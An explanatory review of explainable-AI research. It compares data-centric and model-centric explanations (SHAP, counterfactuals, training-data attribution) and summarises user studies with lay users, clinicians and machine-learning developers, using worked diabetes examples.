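# Explanations that combine training data and model behaviour for different groups of AI users

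## What data-centric and model-centric explanations show

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples to make predictions about new cases. A clinic might train one on the records of several thousand patients, some with diabetes and some without, then use it to estimate a new patient's risk of diabetes. Many such models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) seeks to make them understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions.

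Most XAI methods produce model-centric explanations, which describe which inputs matter to a model's predictions, how much, and in which direction. A smaller body of work describes the data a model learned from, including who appears in it and who is missing, who collected it and how, and what is wrong with it. Anik and Bunt (2021) introduced the term "data-centric explanations" for this approach. They started from datasheets, a standard form in which dataset creators document their data for machine-learning specialists, and rewrote the contents as questions and answers for ordinary users.

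Published definitions of model-centric explanations are less precise than they appear. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), a study of healthcare workers who corrected a diabetes model, defines model-centric methods as estimating the importance of a model's parameters and hyperparameters (the settings that developers fix before training). Yet its main example, SHAP, scores the model's inputs, such as blood glucose or age. It is safer to define a model-centric explanation as an account of how the trained model uses its inputs, and a data-centric explanation as an account of the training data or of how a case compares with that data.

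Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model or dataset, and a local one covers a single prediction. Data-centric and model-centric explanations can each be global or local, which gives four types.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| **Data-centric** | A chart of blood-glucose values across all the training records | One patient's waist measurement, marked on the distribution for all patients |
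| **Model-centric** | A ranking of the inputs by their average importance to the model | The amount that each input added to or took from one patient's predicted risk |

Anik and Bunt designed their explanations to be global, partly because earlier research had found that global explanations give people more confidence that they understand a model. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and Stiglic, 2023) cites other work in which non-experts preferred local explanations, which cover single decisions, and its dashboard shows where one patient falls within the distribution of the whole patient population. Training-data attribution is another way to give a local data-centric explanation. It identifies the training examples that are relevant to a given prediction, whereas the more common feature attribution divides the prediction among the input's features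 and does not account for the effect of the training data (*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, 2024).

### Charts, rules and counterfactuals

The simplest data-centric explanation is a distribution chart, which shows how many records have each value of a variable. A continuous measure such as waist circumference appears as a curve or an area with a peak where most patients lie, while a category such as physical activity appears as a row of bars. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), a pure explanation of data probably cannot go much beyond summary statistics of this sort and short descriptions ("the classes are balanced"), because anything richer may need assumptions from a model. Documentation of how the data were collected and cleaned is also data-centric.

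Model-centric explanations include feature importance, which scores how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, and rules from a surrogate model. To produce these rules, a developer trains a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the complicated one, then reads its branches as if-then statements like "if glucose is above 130 and body mass index (BMI) is above 30, predict diabetes". In *Explanation User Interfaces*, a review of how interfaces present explanations, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) note that a surrogate can approximate either the whole model or its behaviour around one case. The rules describe the surrogate, so they are wrong about the original model wherever the two disagree.

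A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input, usually the smallest ones, would alter the prediction. A patient might learn that the model would have rated her risk as moderate rather than high if her BMI had been 27 instead of 31. Many designers like counterfactuals because they can be actionable, meaning that they show the user something to do. But an algorithm that searches freely for small changes can suggest ones that a person can't make. Bhattacharya and Stiglic describe a patient who could lower the predicted risk of diabetes by becoming 30 years younger. That may describe the model accurately, but it is useless as advice. They classify counterfactuals separately, as example-based explanations, although the content is model-centric, since the algorithm finds its examples by trying inputs on the model.

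### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP is the feature-importance method in both of these diabetes studies. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for splitting the winnings of a team fairly among its players. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the formula for the contribution of feature *j* in a model with *M* features:

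$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is any group of features that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of features in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction one would expect from knowing only those features. The term in square brackets is therefore the change in the expected prediction when one also learns feature *j*. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. For example, glucose, BMI and age can be learned in six orders. Glucose comes first in two, last in two, second after BMI in one and second after age in one. The formula therefore gives learning glucose a weight of 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/3 when both of the others are known, and 1/6 each when only BMI or only age is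 known.

The average prediction plus all the contributions always equals the patient's own prediction, so a positive contribution means that a feature raised the prediction relative to the average. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model around a single case and does not guarantee this sum. Aas and colleagues point out that LIME's baseline is also the average for similar people rather than for everyone.

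For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the formula collapses if the features are independent of one another. Learning feature *j* then shifts the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else one already knows. Every square bracket in the sum has the same value, the fractions in front add up to 1, and what remains is

**contribution = weight × (patient's value − training mean).**

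Exact calculation is seldom practical for real models because the number of groups *S* doubles with every added feature. Aas and colleagues put the limit at about ten features. The usual approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples some of the groups and fills in the unknown features with values from the training records, as if the features were independent. Because it ignores the dependence between BMI and waist circumference, it will combine one patient's BMI with another patient's waist circumference and run the model on a combination that nobody has. Aas and colleagues warn that strong dependence can make the explanations very wrong, even for a linear model.

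The baseline in all these calculations is an average over data, normally the training data, and this has led to some confusion over names. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, call SHAP and LIME data-centric, and keep "model-centric" for a logical analysis of the trained model whose results do not vary with the properties of the data. That is the reverse of the usage in the user studies. Rules have moved about as well: Bhattacharya and Stiglic count data-driven rules as data-centric, while Bhattacharya and colleagues count rules from a surrogate as model-centric. One way to sort out most cases is to imagine keeping the data and swapping the model. A distribution chart would stay exactly as it was. SHAP values, surrogate rules and counterfactuals would generally change. (Training-data attribution would change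 too, so it fits the scheme less neatly, though what it shows the user is data.)

### Six measurements and four false zeros

An invented example shows what can go wrong when a user sees a SHAP value and nothing else. A linear model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and one of its inputs is blood glucose, with a weight of 0.005. The training data holds ten patients. Six have a glucose value of 100. Nobody measured the other four, and the database stored each gap as a 0. The training mean is therefore 60, and a patient with a value of 100 gets a contribution of

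0.005 × (100 − 60) = +0.20.

A nurse who reads this on a screen sees glucose adding 20 percentage points to the patient's risk, and will probably conclude that the patient's glucose is high. In fact it is the same as every glucose value that anyone measured. Now remove the four false zeros from the average and hold the weight fixed. The mean rises to 100, and the contribution becomes

0.005 × (100 − 100) = 0.

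The patient's score has not changed. The 0.20 is now part of the baseline, because the average prediction has risen by that amount. Before the correction, each of the four unmeasured patients had a contribution of −0.30, as though low glucose were protecting them. The false zeros also distort a global ranking. A common global score is the average size of the contributions, ignoring their sign. For glucose, this is 0.24 with the false zeros and 0 without them.

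The SHAP value correctly measures how far this patient's glucose moves the model's output from the average over the records, but the records are bad. Readers can't see this from a list of contributions, but they can see it from a distribution chart with one bar at 100 and another nearly as tall at 0, if they know that a living person cannot have a blood glucose of zero.

This example holds the weight fixed, but in practice someone would retrain the model on the corrected data and the weight would change too. (With these ten patients, the model could not learn a weight for glucose at all, since all the real values are the same.) Holding the weight fixed helps show which explanations depend on the mean. Suppose the patient's score is 0.60 and the clinic treats 0.50 as the limit for high risk. A counterfactual would give 80 as the glucose value at which the patient reaches the limit, with or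 without the false zeros, because the calculation uses the weight and not the mean. That value is still unreliable, because the model learned the weight from the same faulty records.

False zeros of this kind occur in real data. Bhattacharya and colleagues built their system on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which contains the records of 768 women and has an abnormally high number of zeros in many of its variables. They chose it for its faults, expecting healthcare workers to recognise them. One participant who saw the extreme values on screen reasoned that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system".

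Charts of the data cannot show whether the model uses a feature. For the same ten patients, the glucose chart is identical whether the model gives glucose a weight of 0.005 or 0. A model may even ignore a variable that doctors know to be important, because another variable carries nearly the same information. In Bhattacharya and Stiglic's dashboard, the data-centric panels used colour to compare a patient's measurements with recommended ranges, and by design did not show how much the model relied on each measurement. A waist measurement in red therefore means that the waist is outside the recommended range, but users need the feature-importance panel to see whether it raised the predicted risk a great deal or hardly at all. Similarly, a chart with very few older patients is a good reason to check the predictions for older patients, but it does not establish that those predictions are worse.

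The logical case for giving people both kinds of explanation rests on these two gaps. Anik and Bunt reached a similar view through interviews. Three of their nine machine-learning experts wanted to know the factors behind a decision before judging whether a system was fair, and the paper proposes data-centric explanations as a complement to the established kind. But a person with twice as much to read may take in less of it, so whether people do better with both has to be tested. Bhattacharya and colleagues did this with three versions of a dashboard. Both kinds also fail when the reader does not know what the variables mean. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* makes this point about incomprehensible data attributes. For example, the Pima data includes a "diabetes pedigree function", a score for family history, and a histogram or SHAP value for it will be of little use to someone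 who has never heard of it.

### Lay users, domain experts and machine-learning experts

Which of these gaps matters most depends on the user. A domain expert, such as a nurse in patient care, knows the field where the AI is applied but may not know any machine learning. A machine-learning expert has training in building or analysing models. A lay user has neither kind of expertise.

"Expert" on its own is thus ambiguous, and the literature uses it both ways. In the same paper, Bhattacharya and Stiglic call nurses and physicians healthcare experts and "non-expert users", meaning people who may specialise in an application domain but lack machine-learning knowledge. Both labels are fair. In the example of the false zeros, a nurse would know at once that a glucose of zero is impossible but might have no idea that a SHAP value depends on a training mean, while a data scientist might know about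 the mean and see nothing odd in the zero. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a hand-off problem in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, but the clinicians or road-safety managers who receive it want to know whether they can trust the data sources and what would happen if they intervened. The paper also divides the technical side into data analysts and data scientists.

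Studies set different thresholds for expertise, and some are low. Anik and Bunt counted participants as experts if they had taken at least one course in machine learning. People with a background in computer science or engineering but no machine learning were "intermediate", and everyone else was a "beginner". Some beginners knew more about machine learning than some intermediates because they had learned about it from their jobs or the news. Patients are also hard to classify. They usually have no medical training, but the diabetic patients in Bhattacharya and Stiglic's study knew the risk factors of the disease and were in regular contact with their doctors and nurses, so they were better informed than most lay users. A result for one group may therefore not apply to another with the same label.

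### Two meanings of "hybrid"

"Hybrid explanation" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. Bhattacharya and colleagues use it for content, and their hybrid dashboard puts data-centric and model-centric explanations on one screen. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, uses it for format, meaning a visual explanation together with a textual one. A bar chart of SHAP values with a sentence underneath is hybrid in format, but its content is purely model-centric. If a screen shows a glucose histogram next to that chart, with no text, it is hybrid only in content.

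Below, "hybrid" refers only to an explanation's content, and explanations that combine words and graphics are called text-and-chart explanations. Evidence for text-and-chart explanations, some of it from lay users, is not evidence for combining data with model behaviour. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) uses "hybrid" even more broadly, for any mixture drawn from nine types of explanation, including counterfactual, statistical and case-based explanations.

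### What the studies measure

Several outcomes recur in the user studies, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. One outcome is understanding, which can be objective or perceived. Objective understanding is how well participants answer questions that have correct answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured it with a "mental model" questionnaire whose expected answers were fixed in advance. Perceived understanding is how well participants say they understand, for instance by rating their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale. An easy-to-read chart can raise perceived understanding without raising objective understanding. For example, the nurse who misreads +0.20 as "high glucose" may feel that she has understood the prediction very well.

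Bhattacharya and colleagues measured workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which participants rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance. Workload matters particularly for hybrid explanations because adding panels can easily overload users. The researchers also measured what participants achieved with the explanations, rather than what they thought of them, by recording the diabetes model's accuracy after participants had edited its training data and retrained it, a practice known as model steering.

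Trust is usually self-reported too. Anik and Bunt combined several seven-point ratings into a trust score between 6 and 42. They list the lack of behavioural data as a limitation of their study, since they don't know whether participants would have followed the system's decisions. A higher trust score is also not always better. If someone trusts the model less after seeing four impossible zeros out of ten in the glucose chart, they have read the explanation correctly.

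## Explaining training data to beginners and to model developers

Anik and Bunt adapted datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, for ordinary users. A datasheet records why and how a dataset was created, what it contains, which uses suit it, and how it is distributed and maintained. Anik and Bunt piloted infographics, flowcharts and different selections of this information before settling on questions and answers in five categories: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. The main screen lists the categories with a short description of each. A user who opens "collection", for example, can read how many items the dataset holds and how they were labelled. Pilot participants said this made the amount of information manageable, because they could go straight to the topics that interested them.

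The people who know a dataset best may not be good at explaining it to others. Heger, Marquis and colleagues found in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* that practitioners often had difficulty providing the information that someone unfamiliar with their datasets might need.

### The first interviews

Anik and Bunt showed an early version of the prototype to 17 people, recruited through posters on a university campus and personal contacts. Only two were machine-learning experts. Nine of the 17 did not know that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that a computer program "should be fair" because computers are accurate in most things. All 17 liked the idea of explanations about training data, and 16 thought such explanations could affect their trust in a system.

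Three participants found the answers too shallow, and the researchers lengthened almost all of them. For a set of face photographs, they had originally written only that the labels came from external sources. They revised this to explain that an operator had looked at each face and the context of the photograph to decide which expression it showed. The researchers also dropped three questions, about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, because participants understood the answers but did not find them very useful. This is a reasonable way to shorten a screen, although information about funding can matter when there is a conflict of interest.

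Both experts had reservations. One feared that the general public would not understand the material on how the data had been processed, and also thought that an "issues" tab would lead people to complain about the dataset no matter how fair the system was.

### Trust in four imagined systems

The second study had 27 participants: 9 experts, 8 intermediates and 10 beginners. Each considered four imagined systems. One estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending and recommended a bail decision, and another recognised facial expressions. The explanations for these two contained red flags, such as lopsided demographics, small samples and earlier problems with the dataset. The other two systems, which recommended university admission decisions and identified speakers from recordings, had fairly balanced data. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each explanation and were interviewed for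 40 to 60 minutes at the end. The median ratings were as follows.

| Measure (range of the scale) | Balanced data | Data with red flags | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.00 | 26.50 | 0.00028 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.50 | 17.50 | 0.00008 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.011 |
| Explanation gave ideas about the data (1–7) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.791 |

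The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the two kinds of scenario. Participants trusted the systems with worse data less but found the explanations equally informative in both cases, as they should if the explanations are useful warnings.

The gap in trust may also have come from the systems themselves, because the bail and facial-expression systems always had the bad data and the other two always had the good data. Someone who dislikes the idea of an algorithm advising on bail might have given that system a low score even without seeing an explanation. A group that rated the same four systems with no explanations would have shown how much of the gap existed without them. Anik and Bunt left this condition out so they could cover more scenarios, citing earlier research in which users responded well to explanations.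 We therefore can't tell from their study whether people who read a data-centric explanation trust a system more, less or about as much as people who read no explanation.

In the interviews, all 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, though not always in the same direction. Five trusted the systems more just because they came with an explanation. This is a little worrying, since a company could earn such trust by publishing almost anything. For the other 22, the content mattered. One beginner credited a system for its openness but considered a 3.7% margin of error unacceptable in facial recognition. An intermediate participant had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and would probably have had more confidence without the explanation. From it, the participant learned that the work had gone to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small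 online tasks for pay.

Of the 27 participants, 18 said demographic information had the most influence. Two experts used it to look for people like themselves. One said that if a university rejected their application, they would check what share of the training records came from Indian students and doubt the decision if it was only 1%. These participants used explanations of the whole dataset to question a single decision.

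All the participants wanted such explanations for high-stakes systems, but 22 saw no need for them with advertisements or video recommendations. Twenty-one said the explanations helped them judge a system's fairness at least to some extent. The other six, including the three experts who had asked for the factors behind a decision, did not find information about the data sufficient. In *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, Anik and Bunt (2021) therefore suggested combining explanations of training data with explanations of the decision process, and studying which kind users look at first and how the two complement each other. Their experiments in 2024 and 2026 varied only how they presented the training data, and so did not test these hybrid explanations.

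### What 27 people can show about expertise

Median trust was 28.00 among beginners, 26.75 among intermediates and 31.50 among experts, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.342). This does not show that data-centric explanations work equally well for everyone, because the experts' median was 4.75 points above the intermediates', slightly more than the highly significant 4.50-point gap between balanced data and red flags.

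The study can detect a difference between the two kinds of data more easily than a difference between levels of expertise. Every participant rated both kinds of data, so a person who gives high scores to everything raises both sides of that comparison equally. The comparison of expertise is between eight people and nine or ten others, and a few generous raters in one group can move its median by several points. With two groups of nine, a difference must be roughly 1.4 standard deviations or larger to have an 80% chance of being detected. The spread of the trust scores suggests a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, so the study would often have missed a true difference smaller than 7 or 8 points.

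To show that expertise makes no practical difference, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then recruit enough people to rule out a gap of that size. Anik and Bunt do not claim to have done this, and they note that some effects of expertise might become significant with a larger sample.

The experts worried mainly about understanding, and even a firm finding of equal trust would not mean equal understanding. Four of the nine experts thought the explanations would be more useful to people with a background in machine learning. One predicted that the idea of training data would "go over their head" for people without that background, at least at the beginning. No beginner or intermediate participant shared this concern. All but one of the participants found the explanations easy to understand, and the exception blamed the difficulty on English not being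 their first language.

Anik and Bunt wonder whether people who build these systems underestimate their users. They may well do so, since some non-experts drew sensible conclusions from the explanations. One beginner, for instance, liked the bar charts because she or he could see at once whether the data came mainly from white people, from men or from one country. But the study had no questions with correct answers, so reports that the explanations were easy to read are evidence only that participants felt they understood them.

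### More detail and more confidence

*Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023) sets out an agenda for studying the harm that such explanations might do, but reports no new results. Anik and Bunt then had 39 people critique an automated hiring system for *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024). Some used the question-and-answer format, and others read a "data story", which presents information about the training data as a narrative. The format affected what participants emphasised, how accurate their critiques were and how useful they found the explanation.

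Participants with the question-and-answer format made more targeted criticisms and felt more in control, according to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, a summary on Anik's website. However, they investigated only what they already suspected and missed issues they did not know to ask about. A nurse using a diabetes model, for example, might never open the category that mentions false zeros. People in the 2021 pilots had liked the format because it let them concentrate on what interested them. The summary recommends narratives for broad checks on a system and questions and answers for targeted investigation.

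The latest study, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), tested how much detail to give. It compared summary and detailed explanations with the same core content, with and without progressive disclosure, which hides information until the user asks for it. The 32 participants reported more trust, fairness and understanding with the detailed versions, and preferred them despite reporting a higher cognitive load. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, although participants felt they learned more with it. Anik and Bunt conclude that transparency comes from providing detail rather than minimising it.

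Anik and Bunt (2026) are more cautious about these results in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They note that the detailed explanations did well on the usual measures but may have led people to overestimate how well they understood the system, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The researchers had tried to test objective understanding by asking participants for each system's advantages and disadvantages and assessing the accuracy of their answers. This test was limited because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed explanations, which Anik and Bunt think may reflect confirmation bias. The summaries, by contrast, sometimes left people uncertain.

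Extra workload was a smaller problem. Even with the detailed explanations, workload averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The study gives reason to treat ratings of satisfaction or perceived understanding as weak evidence for hybrid explanations, which put even more information on the screen.

As one remedy, the position paper proposes a warning label. For a training-data explanation, the label could state that the information helps readers assess the data's coverage and limitations at a high level, but cannot verify that an individual prediction is correct or fair. The paper also suggests giving readers something to do next, such as inspecting part of the data, reporting a concern or asking for a human to review the case. The researchers had left such options out of their experiment to isolate the effects of detail and progressive disclosure.

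### Tracing an error to training examples

Developers can already do something about the data, because they can change it and train the model again. When a model makes a mistake, a summary of the whole dataset may be less useful to them than a list of the records responsible. Training-data attribution aims to provide that list. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, define the attribution of a prediction on a test case *z* to a training record *zᵢ* as

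$$\mathrm{TDA}(z_i, z) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{\setminus i}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$$

The loss, 𝓛, is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. θ stands for the parameters the model learned from all the data, and θ with the subscript ∖*i* for those it learns if the developer deletes record *i* and retrains the model. A negative result means deleting the record reduces the loss, so the record was harming this prediction. A positive result means the record was helping.

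Calculating this directly for a million records would take a million rounds of training. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, give an estimate without any retraining:

$$\mathrm{TDA}(z_i, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z;\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term is the gradient of the loss on the training record, which measures how much that loss changes as each parameter changes. *H*, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the average loss over all *n* training records curves around the learned parameters. If it curves sharply, deleting one record moves the parameters very little, because even a small move would noticeably raise the loss on the other records. Multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse of *H* and dividing by *n* gives an estimate of how far the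 parameters would move if the record were deleted. Multiplying that estimate by the gradient for the test case gives the estimated change in the loss on that case.

A very simple model shows how close the estimate can be. Suppose the model predicts the average blood glucose in its training data for everyone, and the loss is the squared error. The data contains nine genuine values of 100 and one false zero, so the model predicts 90. For a new patient whose true value is 110, the loss is 20², or 400. Deleting the false zero raises the prediction to 100 and cuts the loss to 100, so the exact attribution is −300. Deleting a genuine value lowers the prediction to about 88.9 and increases the loss by about 46.

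The influence formula gives −360 and +40. These figures are approximate, because the formula assumes a small change, and one record in ten is a large part of the dataset. But both signs are correct, and a developer who sorted the records from most harmful to most helpful would find the false zero at the top.

For deep neural networks, *H* is so large that developers need further approximations, and researchers have questioned how reliable these are. Exact calculation also requires the training algorithm, which an outsider may not have. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the common case in which someone has only the finished model. It treats attribution as a measure of how sensitive that model is to each training example, and uses further training to assess that sensitivity.

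### What practitioners want to know about the data

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners from their own network, mainly from areas that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk. Six built models. The other four used AI tools at work, two in human resources and two in healthcare. None was familiar with training-data attribution.

The users knew little about the training data and had other priorities. Two did not know what data their tools might have been trained on. A doctor was curious but called looking into training data a "luxury" that took time, and said any back-and-forth with the system was "absolutely unrealistic". The doctor would have liked to see training cases similar to the current one, to help judge how far to trust a prediction. Researchers have tested such explanations with medical and other images. Three chatbot users were interested in examples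 that would add information or help them ask better questions.

Most of the developers' work was on data. Several used standard model architectures and spent their time collecting, checking and correcting records. "[What] drives your model is your data", one explained. Two said they checked the data before the model when something went wrong. The developers described problems such as missing values, missing or wrong labels, outdated records, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and shifts between the training data and the data a model later received in use. When the interviewers asked which training examples might be important, developers suggested those that were mislabelled, unusual, or close to or far from the boundary where the model's decision changes.

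The table sets these questions beside those that participants raised in Anik and Bunt's study.

| Reader | Questions about the data | Possible use of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person assessing a system (Anik and Bunt) | Who is in the data? How did someone collect it? What errors does it contain? | Decide whether to trust the system or doubt its fairness |
| Doctor using a prediction (Nguyen and colleagues) | Has the model learned from cases like this one? | Decide how far to rely on the prediction |
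| Chatbot user (Nguyen and colleagues) | Which examples would help me ask a better question? | Rephrase the request |
| Developer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Which records are wrong, unusual or close to the decision boundary? | Correct the data and retrain the model |

The table draws on small studies that asked different people different questions, so it can't show how common each concern is. The groups' concerns also overlap. Anik and Bunt's participants cared about errors too, but saw them as a reason to have less confidence in a system, whereas developers wanted to find and fix the faulty records.

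Some developers doubted that attribution to a single record would help. One thought that an individual example was unlikely to be informative in a large dataset, and wanted to see relevant data at the "collection level". The same research group followed this up in 2024 with an online survey of 31 people who had experience of building models. (The write-up also mentions six interviews with developers. Its quotations match those from the ten interviews, so these are almost certainly the same six developers and not a new sample.)

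Survey participants took the role of a developer at a company with a bird-recognition app and a credit-scoring app. For each app, they saw one wrong prediction and could adjust a tool that showed training examples relevant to that prediction. They chose whether the tool defined relevance by the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times its normal weight. They also chose whether to measure that effect through the loss or one of two probabilities, and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

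| Setting | Choices across both apps |
|---|---|
| Definition of relevance | Extra weight 39%, removal 38%, changed label 23% |
| Measure of the effect | Loss 48%, probability of the correct class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| Number of examples | Ten 64%, three to nine 36%, one or two 0% |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant, and since ten was the maximum, some participants might have wanted more. Nobody chose the single-example option, which corresponds to standard training-data attribution, where one measures how removing one record changes the loss. Participants said a group gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their ideas about its cause, though some wanted the group small enough to analyse manageably.

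Participants' choice of action often depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Those who suspected that a class had too little variety in the data tended to suggest collecting or generating more examples, and a list of records to delete is not much help with that. A few tried every option and submitted the one with the largest gain in performance. As with the trust ratings, these results are about preferences. The participants did not repair a model afterwards, so the survey can't show whether their chosen settings would have led to better repairs.

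A large language model's output may depend on thousands of documents, but people can read only a few of them. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* therefore proposes a score for how useful a small selection is in explaining a model's output. An auditor may want to know only which document best supports what a model has written. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier study how to find that document in *DataDignity*, using 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles so that they know the correct source. This test differs from the one in the attribution formula, because removing a document that supports an answer would not necessarily change the answer.

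Some developers in the interviews already used model-centric tools. Two used SHAP, and one looked at attention maps, which show the parts of an input that a model weights most. One developer suggested combining training-data attribution with feature attribution for debugging, and the research group later recommended this. For example, feature importance could show that a credit model relied heavily on income for a wrong prediction, and the attributed records could then show whether several similar applicants had incorrect incomes in the training data. The survey offered participants only the training examples, so it did not test whether developers would find errors faster with both kinds of explanation.

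## Text, charts and both together for experts and lay users

The developers in Nguyen and colleagues' survey chose the explanations they wanted, but nobody checked whether those explanations helped them. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert examined both preference and performance in a 2021 experiment that gave visual and textual explanations to experts and lay users. The lay users liked the visual explanations more but understood the textual ones better. In a later paper, Szymanski and colleagues say these lay users preferred formats that they "unknowingly performed worse with". *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, summarises the same experiment as showing that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

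Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert then found that lay users understood text and charts together better than charts alone. However, the setting was low-stakes, and text can help only if readers find it relevant. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text generated for the reader's context. Laypeople reported understanding each version better than the one before. Domain experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text because they could interpret the SHAP output themselves, and they wanted any text to be short. These ratings measured perceived understanding, and one item asked people whether they agreed that combining text and visuals had improved their understanding, a wording that rather encourages agreement.

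### Recommendations for people with chronic pain

Szymanski and Verbert's group next worked on health with IDEWE, Belgium's largest occupational health service. They built a phone app for people with chronic muscle and joint pain. After a flare-up, the user records how bad the pain was, what was happening at the time, and how they reacted. The app then recommends one or more of 39 short modules. Someone who felt frightened might get a mindfulness exercise, while someone who stopped all activity might get advice on taking a short break and continuing with something lighter.

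The researchers designed six kinds of explanation for these recommendations and tried them on 11 lay users. Slides published by S+T+ARTS (2025) show three designs from the group's 2022 work: a word cloud, a feature-importance chart, and the same chart with percentages. Most participants favoured feature importance because it gave a complete overview, though it could be a lot to take in. Text appealed to people who already agreed with the recommendation and wanted to know more about the topic, and to people who wanted less on the screen. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026) also reports problems with designs that highlighted negative emotions. These problems are specific to health. Someone in pain may not welcome a chart that picks out "scared" as the main reason for the advice, even if the chart is accurate.

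In a four-month trial, 249 people used the app with either text or a chart. Some found the text too general and complained, for example, that advice about activity did not reflect what they had been doing. The ergonomists on the project wrote more varied text in response.

The main test of text and charts together had 262 participants, all with recent experience of chronic pain. Of these, 143 began with text and 119 with a simplified feature-importance chart. Everyone then recorded a second pain episode and saw both formats together. Of those who had started with the chart, 83.7% preferred the combined version, as did 73.7% of those who had started with text.

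Participants said the text was detailed but dull and hard to scan. The chart was quick to read, but some people took it for a summary of what they had typed in rather than an explanation. The preference for text differs from the 2021 result. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people dealing with their health need information more than visual appeal.

The ratings are harder to interpret. Participants scored each version for trust, transparency, persuasiveness, satisfaction and usefulness. The 2023 workshop paper reports a significant improvement only in usefulness, whereas the 2026 journal article, which also describes a study of 262 people, reports significant improvements in all five. Even the usefulness result looks uncertain. When the workshop paper divides participants by personality, the average usefulness rating rises by 1.6 points out of 100 in one half and falls by 3.9 in the other.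 Those figures do not clearly show an overall rise, although they leave out people with the median score. Everyone also saw the combined version second, after practising with the logbook. The stated preference is therefore a firmer result than the ratings, but the study did not test understanding.

### Need for cognition and ease of satisfaction

The personality measure in that division was need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy activities that require thinking. The table shows how average ratings changed when participants moved from text or charts alone to both together.

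| Rating (0–100) | Lower need for cognition | Higher need for cognition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.9 | −4.0 | 0.024 |
| Transparency | +1.9 | −3.7 | 0.027 |
| Usefulness | +1.6 | −3.9 | 0.039 |

People who enjoy thinking may have rated the fuller explanation lower because they had little use for it. Szymanski and colleagues point to earlier research on music recommendations, in which such people benefited from explanations only when a recommendation did not match their expectations. Most participants in the pain study agreed with the recommendations. Both halves of the participants still preferred the combined version, with an average of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

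These differences are small compared with the spread between individuals, which was around 20 points. The researchers also made ten comparisons, covering five ratings for each of two traits, and none of the differences would be significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

The other trait was ease of satisfaction, a person's tendency to be pleased with things. People who scored high on it gave higher ratings to every explanation. Their average trust was 71.5, against 56.4 for the rest. This 15-point gap is far larger than any change in average trust from adding a second format. In a study that gives different explanations to different people, a few easily pleased participants could easily make a design look better than it is.

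### One cancer risk in bars and in sentences

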